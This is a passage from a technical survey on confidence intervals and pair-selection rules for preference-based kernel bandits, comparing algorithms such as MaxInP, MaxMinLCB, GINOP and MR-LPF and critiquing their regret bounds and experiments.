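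Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, built such a set for kernels and showed how to compute the largest utility difference in it. The representer theorem reduces the search to a convex problem over the utilities of the compared options and the new one.

The radius r has to be large enough for the set to contain the true function, and the betting argument gives a short way to derive it. For any fixed function f', the argument uses the probability that f' assigns to the observed labels divided by the probability that the true function f assigns to them. Each new label multiplies this ratio by a factor with expected value 1, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the ratio ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. If it never does, the loss of the true function never exceeds that of f' by more than log(1/δ).

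We can cover all competitors at once by choosing N functions such that every function of norm at most B is within ε of one of them. A radius of log(N/δ) + 3εn is then enough, and setting ε = 1/n makes the second term 3.

In the running example, if A wins 5,000 of 10,000 comparisons with B, about 10,000 functions cover the possible differences and r is about 15. The loss-based interval then has a half-width of 0.027, about half that of the quarter-width interval with κ. If the norm bound were 5, the loss-based interval would barely change, unlike the one with κ.

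Xu and colleagues use a cruder inequality, based only on how much one label can change the log-likelihood ratio. Their radius therefore grows like √n, and the interval for a single pair shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. Their bound on how fast the set shrinks again depends on the smallest slope, because they convert errors in probability into errors in utility at the worst possible rate.

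### GINOP and the locally sensitive eluder dimension

Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, removed the √n from the radius and most of the κ from the analysis. If utilities lie between −B and B, their radius is

r = 5/2 + 60(2B + 1) log(N(e + log(1 + n))/δ).

Their algorithm, GINOP, fits f̂ by maximum likelihood and computes for each pair the width ω(x, x'), the most that any two functions in the set differ in their values of f(x) − f(x'). It then compares the pair with the largest f̂(x) + f̂(x') + ω(x, x'). This favours pairs whose options have high estimated values and whose difference is still uncertain. The width is zero when x and x' are the same option, which discourages comparing an option with itself.

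To bound the regret, we need to know how often ω can still be large at a newly chosen pair. The usual tool is the *eluder dimension*, introduced by Russo and Van Roy in 2013. It is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for each input, some two candidate functions agree closely on all earlier inputs but disagree at that one. The original version measures disagreement by squared differences in function values, which makes the regret bound depend on κ when the data are win-or-lose labels.

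The *locally sensitive* version uses different measures for the past and the present. A pair z counts as a surprise after z₁, …, zₙ if some candidate h' satisfies both

excess(z₁) + … + excess(zₙ) ≤ ε² and s'(h(z)) · (h'(z) − h(z))² > ε².

Here h is the true preference function, s' is the slope of the sigmoid, and excess(zⱼ) is the expected extra log-loss at zⱼ from using h' in place of h. When the error is small, the excess loss is proportional to the slope times the squared error. A lopsided pair, where the slope is small, therefore contributes little to both sides of the definition, and κ cancels.

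For kernels, the information gain bounds this dimension. Ben Yahmed and colleagues show that each surprising pair multiplies the determinant of H/λ by at least 1 + 1/(4(1 + B)). Since the log-determinant is at most 2γ, there are at most about 17γ surprising pairs when B = 1 and 49γ when B = 5. This bound grows roughly in proportion to B, whereas κ grows exponentially with B.

### Where κ survives

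The regret bound for GINOP has two terms. With D for the locally sensitive eluder dimension, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

2√(T · log N · D) + κ · log N · D².

The 2 is one over the square root of ¼, the slope for the best option against itself, which is the pair the algorithm should end up choosing. A comparison can only be lopsided if one of its options is much worse than the best, so a lopsided comparison also adds a lot of regret. The proof uses the fact that the slope at each chosen pair is at least ¼ minus half the regret of that comparison. The total regret R therefore satisfies an inequality of the form R ≤ a + b√R, where only b contains κ, through the sum of the squared widths. Solving for R gives at most 2a + 2b², so κ ends up in a separate term that doesn't grow with √T.

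Akhavan and colleagues have a similar term, with e^b in place of κ. They say it comes from having to explore each of roughly γ directions well enough for the approximations to hold.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues take both D and log N to be of order γ for kernels, which gives 2γ√T + κγ³. The κ term is larger until T reaches κ²γ⁴/4. The table gives approximate values of this threshold, with γ computed as in the earlier sections for λ = 1.

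| Options | Utilities differ by at most 2 (κ = 9.5) | Utilities differ by at most 10 (κ = 22,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 160,000 comparisons | 2 × 10^13 |
| 32 linear features | 4 × 10^11 | 8 × 10^18 |

The public leaderboard with 1.7 million comparisons would be past this point only in the easiest of the four cases. These figures compare two upper bounds without their constants, so they don't show that GINOP performs badly at smaller sample sizes. They do mean that we can conclude little about data sets of realistic size from GINOP's theoretical advantage, a main term without κ.

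The problem is worse for Matérn kernels. The κ term becomes negligible at some sample size only if γ² grows more slowly than √T, which requires a smoothness ν above 3d/2. With 32-dimensional embeddings, ν would have to exceed 48, far above the usual 2.5.

Even this condition looks too optimistic. The bound on the eluder dimension uses the information gain at a penalty proportional to ε, and the regret theorem sets ε = 1/T². But Ben Yahmed and colleagues then insert growth rates for a fixed penalty. For a Matérn kernel, γ depends on the number of comparisons divided by the penalty, so the exponent of T in their bound on D should be three times as large. For linear and squared-exponential kernels, the mismatch changes the bound by only a constant factor.

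An easier way to reduce κ is to leave out obviously bad options from the start. A single gibberish answer in the pool can raise κ from 9.5 to 22,000. In the example with 32 features, removing such answers beforehand makes the point at which the κ term stops dominating about 20 million times lower.

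## Do the intervals contain the truth in practice?

The two papers that derive kernel intervals for preferences measure regret, which depends only on the options an algorithm picks. Neither measures how often the intervals contain the true win probability. Low regret is weak evidence of coverage, because an algorithm can still find the best option when its intervals are much too narrow, provided their centres are roughly right. Very wide intervals can also waste comparisons even when they are valid.

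### A benchmark of confidence sets

Pásztor and colleagues compared four kinds of confidence interval using the same selection rule, which picks the option whose interval has the highest upper end. In their simplified problem, every option faces the same opponent, whose utility is zero. The utilities came from seven standard test functions, rescaled to run from −3 to 3 on a grid of 100 options. The table gives the regret after 2,000 choices, averaged over 20 runs, with standard errors.

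| Function | Kernel logistic | Kernel least squares | Separate interval for each option | Linear logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 24 ± 2 | 96 ± 1 | 480 ± 3 | 1,810 |
| Branin | 75 ± 18 | 45 ± 3 | 142 ± 1 | 1,810 |
| Eggholder | 167 ± 31 | 152 ± 4 | 560 ± 4 | 1,041 |
| Hölder | 57 ± 10 | 150 ± 10 | 426 ± 3 | 106 ± 5 |
| Matyas | 37 ± 9 | 50 ± 2 | 138 ± 1 | 920 ± 1 |
| Michalewicz | 284 ± 4 | 175 ± 3 | 566 ± 4 | 1,810 |
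| Rosenbrock | 8.9 ± 0.3 | 26 ± 1 | 76 ± 1 | 897 ± 121 |

The logistic fit has lower regret than least squares on four functions and higher regret on three. Only four of the seven differences exceed two standard errors. Among those four, the logistic fit does better on Ackley, Hölder and Rosenbrock, and least squares does better on Michalewicz. The two methods compute interval widths in almost the same way, as Pásztor and colleagues note, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of where the intervals are centred.

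The linear model's regret of 1,810 is the largest possible. The best option beats the fixed opponent 95.3% of the time and the worst option 4.7%, a gap of 0.905 per choice, or 1,810 over 2,000 choices. So on three functions, the linear model picked the worst option every time in every run. Its intervals assumed that utility was linear, and more data could not correct that error.

### The multipliers that the experiments used

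Both kernel methods in this benchmark used β = 1 instead of the theorem's value. Pásztor and colleagues tuned the norm bound B over 1, 2 and 3, along with the penalty and the kernel. All three values of B are too small. With a squared-exponential kernel of variance at most 1, two options can differ in utility by at most √2 times the norm, so a function that runs from −3 to 3 has a norm of at least 4.2. Even in the version of the bound that is a quarter as wide, the bias term LB alone is then at least 1.06, which exceeds the β = 1 they used.

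Kayal and colleagues also fixed β at 1 for their synthetic functions. For the restaurant reviews, they searched over 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, and chose 0.1 for their own algorithm, MR-LPF, and 2 for Pásztor and colleagues' MaxMinLCB. The theoretical values are far larger. Ratings rescaled to run from −3 to 3 can differ by up to 6, so κ is about 405. With their penalty of 0.05 and a 95% guarantee, the formula for MR-LPF gives a β of about 75 in the first round and 10 in later rounds. For MaxMinLCB, the anytime formula gives more than 110 before adding the information gain.

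The tuned β measures how much exploration suits each algorithm, not how wrong the fitted model could be. Two algorithms using the same model on the same restaurants needed values 20 times apart, although the theory gives them first-round values within about a factor of two. Tuning β also took repeated runs on a task whose answers were known, which is impossible when the comparisons come from real people and each one can be collected only once.

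After this tuning, the intervals no longer have a stated coverage, although the ranking of pairs by σ is unaffected. With β = 0.1, the half-width can never exceed 0.14, because σ for a pair is at most √2 under this kernel. Before the first label arrives, the intervals therefore span at most 36% to 64%, while some true win probabilities may be as high as 99.8%.

### Measured coverage

For numerical observations, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) measured the coverage of intervals with a fixed multiplier. It drew 100 random functions of norm 10 and generated 10,000 noisy data sets from each, with 100 observations per data set. With the multiplier β set to 2, a common choice in practice, the interval failed to contain the whole function in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function.

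The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, close to the largest value possible for that average, so the failure rate was near zero for many functions and near 100% for others. This is probably because the observations covered only a quarter of the domain. Far from the data, the interval is close to 0 ± 2, and whether a function leaves that interval does not depend on the noise.

The same paper then reports 10,000 runs on one such function using SafeOpt, an algorithm that tries only options whose lower bound is above a safety threshold. When β was 2, SafeOpt tried an unsafe option in 2,862 runs. With the theoretical multiplier and the true norm, it never did, although the guarantee would have allowed this in 100 runs. The theoretical interval was valid here, but probably wider than necessary.

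For preferences, *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) reports coverage close to 95% for its 95% confidence sets in six simulated settings. Each figure is for the unknown function at a single point and comes from 100 repetitions. The standard error is therefore about two percentage points, which is small enough to rule out serious undercoverage but too large to distinguish 93% from 97%. The simulations also do not test coverage for all pairs at once.

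### When the norm bound is a guess

SafeOpt was also tested with B set too low, at 2.5 instead of the true 10. In that test, 1,338 of the 10,000 runs tried an unsafe option, 13 times the permitted number.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reviews the known formulas for the norm and finds none that turns realistic prior knowledge into an upper bound B. Data can show that B is too small but not that it is large enough, because the function may have a narrow spike between the observed options.

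Choosing a very large B widens the intervals, and does so more for preferences than for numerical observations, because B also sets κ unless the user has a separate limit on utility differences. Raising B from 1 to 2 raises κ from 9.5 to 57 and makes the interval about six times as wide.

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimate B, the upper bound on the true function's norm, from numerical data. They generate random functions that fit the observations up to noise, compute their norms, and set B near the top of the range. If the true norm behaves like another draw from the same distribution, it is unlikely to exceed nearly all of the computed norms. Under this assumption, 93 random functions are enough to be 95% confident that B is at least the true norm with probability 95%.

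But the user chooses how large the random weights in these functions can be, and larger weights produce larger norms. The assumption that the true function resembles the random ones is as hard to check as a bound on the norm. The method would also need to be adapted to preference data, because a yes-or-no label doesn't give a utility value for the random functions to match.

### A wrong kernel or length scale

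The kernel's length scale matters as well as its family. A function in the RKHS of a squared-exponential kernel with one length scale may lie outside the RKHS for a longer one. Its norm there is then infinite, so no finite B bounds it.

A length scale that is too short is safer than one that is too long, because the function stays in the kernel's function space. Its norm grows by at most a factor of (ℓ/ℓ')^(d/2) when the length scale falls from ℓ to ℓ'. With 32-dimensional embeddings, however, halving the length scale could multiply the norm by 2^16, or 65,536, and a bound that allows for this growth is useless in practice.

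Pásztor and colleagues chose the length scale that gave the best performance. Kayal and colleagues used 0.1 throughout, both for functions on a line and for 32-dimensional restaurant embeddings. The confidence theorem does not apply when the kernel is tuned on the labels or is wrong.

### Labels that do not follow Bradley-Terry

Sun and colleagues assume only that annotators choose the better answer more reliably as the difference in utility grows. Under this assumption, a reward model can rank answers correctly even if its win probabilities are wrong. Correct rankings are enough to pick the best answer, but an interval around a win probability also depends on having the right link function.

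Suppose annotators choose at random in 10% of comparisons and follow Bradley-Terry in the rest, and that A's utility exceeds B's by 2 and B's exceeds C's by 2. A then beats B, and B beats C, 84% of the time instead of 88%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to many labels on these two pairs estimates each difference at 1.68 and predicts that A beats C 96.6% of the time, but the true figure is 93.4%. With enough data, the interval for the probability that A beats C shrinks until it excludes the true value, although the ranking is correct.

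The errors can be much larger when a reward model predicts the choices of new annotators. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) compared the Bradley-Terry probabilities of a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, with people's choices on LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two chatbot answers. The mean squared error was 0.337, whereas predicting 50% every time would give 0.25. Label noise adds the same amount to both figures, so the mean squared difference between predicted and true win probabilities was at least 0.087. This corresponds to a root-mean-square error of at least 29 percentage points. Intervals centred on such predictions would have to be very wide to be valid.

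### Widening the interval

The anytime proof can accommodate a wrong model if its error is limited. Suppose some function of norm at most B predicts the win probability of every pair to within ε. Each label then has a bias of at most ε in addition to its noise. In the V⁻¹ norm from the proof, these biases add up to at most ε√n. Carrying this through the remaining steps adds

Lε√(nκ/λ) · σ(z)

to the half-width, plus ε itself for the gap between the best function and the truth.

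When every comparison is between A and B, σ is about √(λκ/n) for large n, so the first term approaches Lκε. With κ = 9.5 and ε = 0.05, the interval is at least ±0.17 however many labels annotators provide. With more directions to learn, the term typically adds Lκε times the square root of the effective dimension to the interval for a compared pair. For 32 linear features and the same ε, this is about 0.67, which makes the interval too wide to be informative.

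Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, find the same square-root factor in earlier guarantees for choosing the best option from a fixed data set. They reduce it to a logarithmic or polylogarithmic factor for a large class of kernels. Their results bound regret, so they do not directly give narrower intervals for win probabilities. Widening an interval also requires a value for ε, which is no easier to obtain than B.

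### Annotators who disagree or share an error

Annotators can disagree in ways that no utility function can represent. Suppose a third of them rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. If they always follow their rankings, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair. More labels narrow the intervals around 50%, but all three true probabilities are about 17 points away.

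A shared bias is harder to notice because the labels may follow Bradley-Terry perfectly. Suppose answer A is better than B by 0.5 in log-odds, but B is longer, and its length adds 1 to its appeal. Annotators then pick B 62% of the time, and the interval correctly narrows around that rate. If they judged only on merit, they would pick B 38% of the time, but a user who wants that rate can't detect the difference from the labels alone.

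Labels can also share errors. The betting argument behind the anytime bound requires each label's noise to average zero given everything before it. Reusing an option doesn't violate this condition if the option's utility is fixed and a new annotator judges each comparison. The condition fails if, for instance, one annotator who dislikes an answer's tone judges every comparison involving it.

*When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026) measures how often intervals contain the truth when comparisons share items. In its model every item meets every other, so 40 items give 780 pairs and 160 items give 12,720. Intervals that treat the pairs as independent contain the truth only 30.7% of the time with 40 items and 15.7% with 160, because the real errors are about 5 and 10 times as large as the stated ones. Formulas that allow for the shared items bring coverage to between 92.8% and 94.0%. In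 a control where pairs share no items, the formula that assumes independence gives 95% coverage. A kernel model would make the same kind of error if it treated a quirk shared between comparisons as independent noise, though the intervals tested here are not kernel intervals.

### Bayesian intervals

The Bayesian alternative treats the utility function as random. Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced it for preferences in 2005, with a Gaussian process as the prior and the cumulative normal curve as the link function. Conditioning the prior on the labels gives a posterior distribution over utility functions. For a given pair, a 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability.

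The posterior has no closed form. The Laplace approximation, which Chu and Ghahramani used, replaces it with a Gaussian centred at its peak. With a sigmoid link and λ = 1, this peak is the kernel logistic fit. The approximate standard deviation has the same formula as σ, except that it uses each comparison's own 1/wᵢ instead of the worst-case κ. Other methods, such as expectation propagation, fit a different Gaussian.

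These intervals are much narrower than the theorem's. After A wins eight of ten comparisons with B, the estimated difference is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.57. The 95% interval for A's win probability runs from 45% to 88%, while the theorem's interval includes every possible probability. After 10,000 comparisons that give a similar estimate, the half-width is 0.9 percentage points, compared with 20 for the theorem's interval.

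The Bayesian guarantee is weaker. If the utilities are drawn from the prior and the posterior is exact, 95% of the intervals contain the truth on average over utility functions. This holds even when earlier labels guide the choice of pairs, so the intervals don't need an extra factor of √γ. But the guarantee covers only one pair at a time, and it can fail completely for a particular utility function. For ten comparisons of A with B, we can compute the Laplace interval's exact coverage by checking all eleven possible numbers of wins.

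| True utility difference | True win probability of A | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% |
| 1 | 73% | 97% |
| 2 | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0% |

The prior gives the difference a standard deviation of 1, which makes a difference of 3 very unlikely. Even after ten straight wins, the upper end of the interval is only 2.91, so the interval misses the true difference of 3 whatever the labels are. The miss is small on the probability scale, 94.8% against 95.3%. More comparisons would correct this for A and B, but the prior still determines the interval for pairs that nobody compares. The prior's variance and length scale therefore matter as much as the constant B and the kernel do for the theorem.

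### Conformal sets and held-out labels

Conformal prediction needs neither a prior nor a norm bound. It fits a model on some of the labels, then scores how surprising each held-out label is under that model. For a new pair, it returns every label whose score is at or below, say, the 98th percentile of the held-out scores. If the new pair and the held-out pairs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, this set contains the new label at least 98% of the time, however poor the model is.

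This guarantee holds only on average over pairs. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) explains that conformal methods can't guarantee coverage at each input without returning degenerate sets. The guarantee also stops applying when an algorithm chooses new pairs because they look promising, since those pairs aren't exchangeable with the held-out ones.

A conformal set is built to contain the label, not the win probability. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Bradley-Terry model to convert label sets into intervals for the win probability. Suppose the label sets miss at most 2% of labels. Then for at least 90% of pairs, the label set has at least an 80% chance of containing the label. If more than 10% of pairs fell below 80%, their misses alone would exceed 2% of all labels. The interval for A's win probability is 80% to 100% when the set contains only a win for A, and 0 to 100%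 when it contains both labels.

More data cannot make prediction sets for individual labels precise. If A beats B 60% of the time, a set with only one label misses at least 40% of the time, so a method allowed to miss only 2% of the time must return both labels for nearly all such pairs. With more data, the kernel interval for the win rate can in principle narrow to a few percentage points around 60%.

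The conformal approach has the advantage that its guarantee weakens gradually when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Liu and colleagues show that the miss rate for utility differences is at most α(1 + Δ/γ), where α is the intended miss rate, γ is the miss rate for labels (not the information gain), and Δ is the average distance between the true and the Bradley-Terry label probabilities. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.02, an average difference of two percentage points raises the bound from 10% to 20%.

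Their language-model experiments use α = 0.30 and γ = 0.20. For a single pair, these settings would show only that the favoured answer wins more than a third of the time, not that it is better. The main experiments use rankings of six answers, which have 720 possible orders. At the same requested coverage, their method gives sets of rankings that are on average 2.78% smaller than those from the standard training method it builds on. Nobody knows the true rewards of these answers, so the experiments do not measure how often intervals for reward differences contain the true values.

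One could also recalibrate the kernel interval directly by collecting many labels on a sample of held-out pairs and raising β until 95% of the intervals contain the observed win rates. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring one pair's win probability to within 0.05 at the 95% level takes 738 comparisons, so 100 pairs would need about 74,000 labels. The resulting β would apply on average to pairs and annotators like those in the sample. It would have to be larger to allow for the remaining error in the observed rates.

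## Which comparisons should be collected next?

Interval widths can guide data collection because intervals are wide for pairs where the labels so far provide little information. With numerical ratings, the usual rule is to try the option whose interval has the highest upper end. That option is either good or poorly understood, so its rating is useful either way.

This rule does not carry over to pairs. The pair with the highest total utility is the best option paired with itself, and that comparison gives no information. As Deb and colleagues point out, its outcome is a fair coin flip whatever the utilities are, so it adds the constant log 2 to the loss and does not change the fit. Comparing the two most uncertain options has the opposite drawback, because both may be poor.

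Theorists measure this trade-off by the regret over T comparisons. If x\* is the best option, comparing x with x' adds

½[P(x\* preferred to x) + P(x\* preferred to x') − 1]

to the regret. This is zero only when both options are as good as the best one, so a learner with low regret must eventually make mostly uninformative comparisons.

### Four selection rules

The interval for the probability that x beats x' has upper end U(x, x') = s(ĥ(x, x')) + βσ(x, x') and lower end L(x, x') = s(ĥ(x, x')) − βσ(x, x'). Two of the four rules restrict the choice to the plausible set M, which contains every option x with U(x, x') ≥ ½ for all x'. An option outside M almost certainly loses to some other option more often than it wins.

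MaxInP, short for maximum informative pair, compares the two plausible options about which the data say least:

(x, x') = the pair in M with the largest σ(x, x').

Saha proposed this rule for linear utilities in 2021, and Pásztor and colleagues extended it to kernels. The labels affect the choice only by shrinking M. Within M, the rule ignores the options' estimated utilities.

POP-BO, by Xu and colleagues, keeps one option from the previous comparison and looks for an optimistic challenger:

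x' = an option from the previous pair, x = the option with the largest U(x, x').

This search can select a challenger because it looks strong or because little is known about it. The challenger then becomes the reference for the next comparison, which avoids a separate search for a reference but means that a poor challenger is used again.

MaxMinLCB, by Pásztor and colleagues, chooses the pair as a game between a leader and a follower. For each possible leader x, the follower is the plausible option against which x has the lowest lower bound:

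x'(x) = the option in M with the smallest L(x, x').

The leader is then the option whose lower bound against its own follower is highest:

x = the option in M with the largest L(x, x'(x)).

The leader is the option with the best worst-case lower bound on its chance of winning, and the follower is the rival against which that bound is lowest. Using the lower bound makes the choice of leader cautious and the choice of follower optimistic, because a lower bound on the leader's chance of winning gives an upper bound on the follower's.

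GINOP, the method of Ben Yahmed and colleagues described earlier, adds the estimated utilities to the width ω of the utility difference:

(x, x') = the pair with the largest f̂(x) + f̂(x') + ω(x, x').

It needs neither a plausible set nor a reference option.

The rules can give different results even with three options. Suppose options 1, 2 and 3 have estimated utilities 1, 0.6 and −0.5, with the following intervals.

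| Pair | Predicted chance that the first option wins | Half-width βσ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 60% | 0.18 |
| (1, 3) | 82% | 0.36 |
| (2, 3) | 75% | 0.38 |

Any of the three options could still be the best. MaxInP compares options 2 and 3, the pair with the widest confidence interval, and leaves out option 1, which appears to be the best. MaxMinLCB makes option 1 the leader, because its lower bound is at least 0.42 against both other options, and makes option 2 the follower. GINOP compares options 1 and 3 if ω is eight times the half-width of the interval, with a factor of four for the slope of the link function and a factor of two for counting both sides of the interval. POP-BO's choice depends on which option the previous comparison left as the reference. If the reference is option 2 or 3, the challenger is option 1, and if the reference is option 1, the challenger is option 2.

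If the estimates are correct, the average utility of the pair falls short of the best option by 0.2 for MaxMinLCB, 0.75 for GINOP and 0.95 for MaxInP. The pair with the smallest shortfall also has the narrowest interval, so its label is likely to be the least informative.

All four rules use earlier labels, so their guarantees require intervals that remain valid under adaptive collection.

### What the regret bounds say

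For three of these rules, the proof shows that each comparison adds to the regret at most a constant times the width of its confidence interval. The widths cannot stay large, because each comparison of an uncertain pair adds to the total information gained, which is at most γ.

MaxInP's regret bound has the simplest argument. If x is plausible and the intervals are valid, x\* beats x with probability at most ½ + 2βσ(x\*, x). Both x\* and x are in M, and MaxInP compares the pair in M with the largest σ. So x\* beats each option in that pair with probability at most ½ + 2βσ, where σ is the value for the chosen pair, and the regret of the comparison is at most 2βσ.

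In GINOP, replacing either member of the chosen pair with x\* cannot produce a higher-scoring pair. Adding the two resulting inequalities shows that the average utility of the chosen pair is within ω(x, x') of the best option's utility.

Pásztor and colleagues' proof for MaxMinLCB bounds the regret of each comparison by (2 + κ/2)βσ, which is 5,500 times the bound for MaxInP when κ = 22,000. The κ term comes from converting a probability into a utility difference and back, which a shorter argument avoids. The function g(a) = s(a) − ½ is zero at a = 0 and concave for positive a, so g(a + b) ≤ g(a) + g(b) for positive a and b. The original proof shows that x\* beats the leader and the leader beats the follower, each with probability at most ½ + 2βσ. So x\* beats the follower with probability at most ½ + 4βσ, and the regret of the comparison is at most 3βσ.

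The table leaves out constants and logarithms. It includes MR-LPF, the method of Kayal and colleagues that collects comparisons in rounds and discards poor options after each round. The last column gives the highest dimension in which the bound guarantees that the average regret per comparison goes to zero, based on the published growth rates of γ for a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5.

| Method | Published regret bound | Highest dimension |
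|---|---|---|
| MaxInP | κγ√T | 4 |
| POP-BO | (γT)^(3/4), dependence on κ not stated | 2 |
| MaxMinLCB | κ²γ√T, or κγ√T by the shorter argument | 4 |
| GINOP | γ√T + κγ³ | 2 |
| MR-LPF | √(γT) | any |

The entries for GINOP and MR-LPF are optimistic, given the problems with their proofs described earlier.

These bounds are a poor guide to which rule to use. The proof for MaxMinLCB relies only on the leader being in the plausible set M and on how the follower is chosen against it, so the same guarantee would hold if the leader were drawn from M at random. Experiments are needed to show whether choosing a strong leader helps.

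### Experiments on test functions and restaurants

Pásztor and colleagues compared six selection rules on the seven test functions from their benchmark of confidence sets and on the restaurant reviews. Every rule used the same kernel logistic fit and intervals, so only the choice of pairs differed. The table gives the regret after 2,000 comparisons, averaged over 20 runs, with standard errors. Always comparing the worst option with itself would give a regret of about 995.

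| Problem | MaxMinLCB | MultiSBM | Doubler | RUCB | IDS | MaxInP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 104 ± 13 | 89 ± 13 | 114 ± 9 | 101 ± 14 | 163 ± 22 | 340 ± 2 |
| Matyas | 125 ± 5 | 106 ± 7 | 136 ± 4 | 106 ± 6 | 128 ± 5 | 136 ± 6 |
| Rosenbrock | 27 ± 4 | 25 ± 5 | 44 ± 12 | 58 ± 7 | 58 ± 13 | 109 ± 2 |
| Ackley | 56 ± 2 | 65 ± 0.5 | 72 ± 2 | 84 ± 0.7 | 111 ± 9 | 120 ± 1 |
| Eggholder | 113 ± 6 | 134 ± 3 | 154 ± 4 | 213 ± 40 | 141 ± 12 | 230 ± 34 |
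| Hölder | 141 ± 26 | 136 ± 15 | 154 ± 3 | 200 ± 28 | 132 ± 15 | 204 ± 20 |
| Michalewicz | 138 ± 14 | 155 ± 10 | 183 ± 11 | 269 ± 46 | 188 ± 21 | 260 ± 40 |
| Restaurants | 175 ± 22 | 199 ± 25 | 263 ± 28 | 214 ± 22 | 255 ± 22 | 409 ± 15 |

MultiSBM selects pairs in the same way as POP-BO, so its column covers both methods. Doubler and RUCB also choose the challenger optimistically, but they draw the reference option at random, Doubler from options it used earlier and RUCB from the plausible set. Information-directed sampling (IDS) pairs the option with the highest estimate with one that offers a lot of information for little regret.

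MaxMinLCB has the lowest regret on only four of the eight problems, although the paper's abstract says that it "consistently outperforms existing algorithms". It beats MultiSBM by more than two standard errors on Ackley and Eggholder and loses by more than two on Matyas. The other five differences are within two standard errors. POP-BO's simple rule is therefore about as good as MaxMinLCB's leader-follower game on these problems, even though POP-BO has the weakest published bound in T.

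MaxInP has the highest or joint-highest regret on seven problems and the second highest on Michalewicz, probably because it keeps comparing uncertain options until their intervals rule them out, even if they look poor.

Pásztor and colleagues also ran MaxMinLCB in their experiments without restricting it to plausible options, although the proof of its guarantee depends on that restriction. They conjecture that the guarantee holds without it.

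Kayal and colleagues compared MR-LPF with MaxMinLCB over 60 runs on the Ackley function, the restaurant data and random functions built from one squared-exponential and two Matérn kernels. They report curves instead of final figures. MR-LPF ends with lower average regret on every problem. Its regret is high at first, stays roughly level within each round and drops sharply at the end of the round, when the algorithm discards options.

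This is surprising given MaxInP's results, because within a round MR-LPF also compares the most uncertain remaining pair. On the restaurants, the tuned multiplier of 0.1 may partly explain the difference, because it lets MR-LPF discard options early, but on the synthetic functions the multiplier was 1, as in Pásztor and colleagues' experiments. The two papers used different penalties and test problems, and neither compared MaxInP with MR-LPF directly.

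Ben Yahmed and colleagues tested GINOP in 2026 with 30 options, 2,000 comparisons and 20 runs. The kernel experiment used the one-dimensional Ackley function and a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5. In that experiment, GINOP had clearly lower regret than POP-BO and MaxMinLCB, and about the same regret as MR-LPF. With linear utilities in 10, 15 and 20 dimensions, it had lower regret than MaxInP and two other methods. With a cosine-shaped reward, it had lower regret than two neural-network methods. These results too appear only as curves.

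They attribute GINOP's advantage to its treatment of κ, but the kernel experiment may exaggerate that advantage. The paper gives the standard Ackley formula without mentioning rescaling, and the function's values span about 14 on the interval used. If those values served directly as utilities, κ was over a million. In that case, 2,000 comparisons would barely change the σ that MaxMinLCB uses if the penalty λ was near 1. Pásztor and colleagues' rescaled functions have a κ of about 400, so GINOP's lead might be smaller on them.

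### Keeping one acceptable option in every pair

A search engine or chatbot that learns from its users shows them every pair it compares, so with MaxInP a user may see two poor answers. Deb and colleagues address this for linear utilities by requiring the better option in each pair to be, on average, nearly as good as the one an existing, trusted system would choose.

An option's score here is its probability of beating the best one available, which depends only on the difference between their utilities. If the trusted option's utility is 1 below the best, its score is 27%. With a tolerance of 10%, the scores of the better option in each pair shown so far must average at least 90% of that, or 24%.

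The MaxInP-BC algorithm keeps a running lower bound on how far the pairs shown so far exceed this requirement. It shows the most informative plausible pair if the bound would stay above zero. Otherwise, it pairs the trusted option with the plausible option that gives the widest interval. Pairing the trusted option with itself would be safe, but learning would stop just when the learner is too uncertain to explore.

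This fallback loses little information. The uncertainty about x against x' is at most the uncertainty about x against the trusted option plus the uncertainty about the trusted option against x', so at least one of those two pairs is at least half as uncertain as the pair MaxInP would have chosen. The extra regret from the constraint then stays below a fixed amount, however long the algorithm runs. In Deb and colleagues' simulations, the unconstrained versions broke the requirement in early rounds in nearly all settings.

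### Comparing whole trajectories

In robotics or a long conversation, an annotator may judge a whole sequence of actions instead of a single option. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) studies this case. An agent acts for H steps, and at each step its action and the current state determine a reward and the probabilities of the possible next states. The learner runs two policies, or rules for choosing actions, from the same starting state. It observes one preference label, which follows the Bradley-Terry model applied to the two total rewards.

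Each total is a sum over steps, so the difference in totals is still linear in the reward's weights, and kernel logistic regression applies as before. A comparison's feature vector is the sum of the first trajectory's features minus the sum of the second's. But κ now depends on trajectory length. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, totals over H steps can differ by up to H, so κ is about 22,000 for 10 steps and 490 million for 20.

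The selection rules above require a pair's σ before anyone compares it. We can't know σ in advance for a pair of trajectories, because the states that a policy will visit are partly random. Pavlovic and colleagues therefore explore by adding noise to the estimated reward. Before each comparison, they draw the noise, a random function, from a Gaussian process whose variance is large for actions and states that past comparisons provide little information about. The agent then acts as if the noisy estimate were the true reward.

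Because of the noise's covariance, the noise summed over any trajectory's steps has a standard deviation proportional to the uncertainty about that trajectory's total reward. The learner therefore explores at the right scale without knowing the trajectory in advance. Each of the two policies uses an independent draw of the noise, so they are likely to behave differently and produce an informative comparison.

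The algorithm also has to learn how actions change the state, working backwards from the last step. Estimates for later steps become the targets for earlier ones, so the confidence bounds must hold for every function that could be a target. Pavlovic and colleagues keep this class of functions small by raising the penalties as the number of comparisons K grows.

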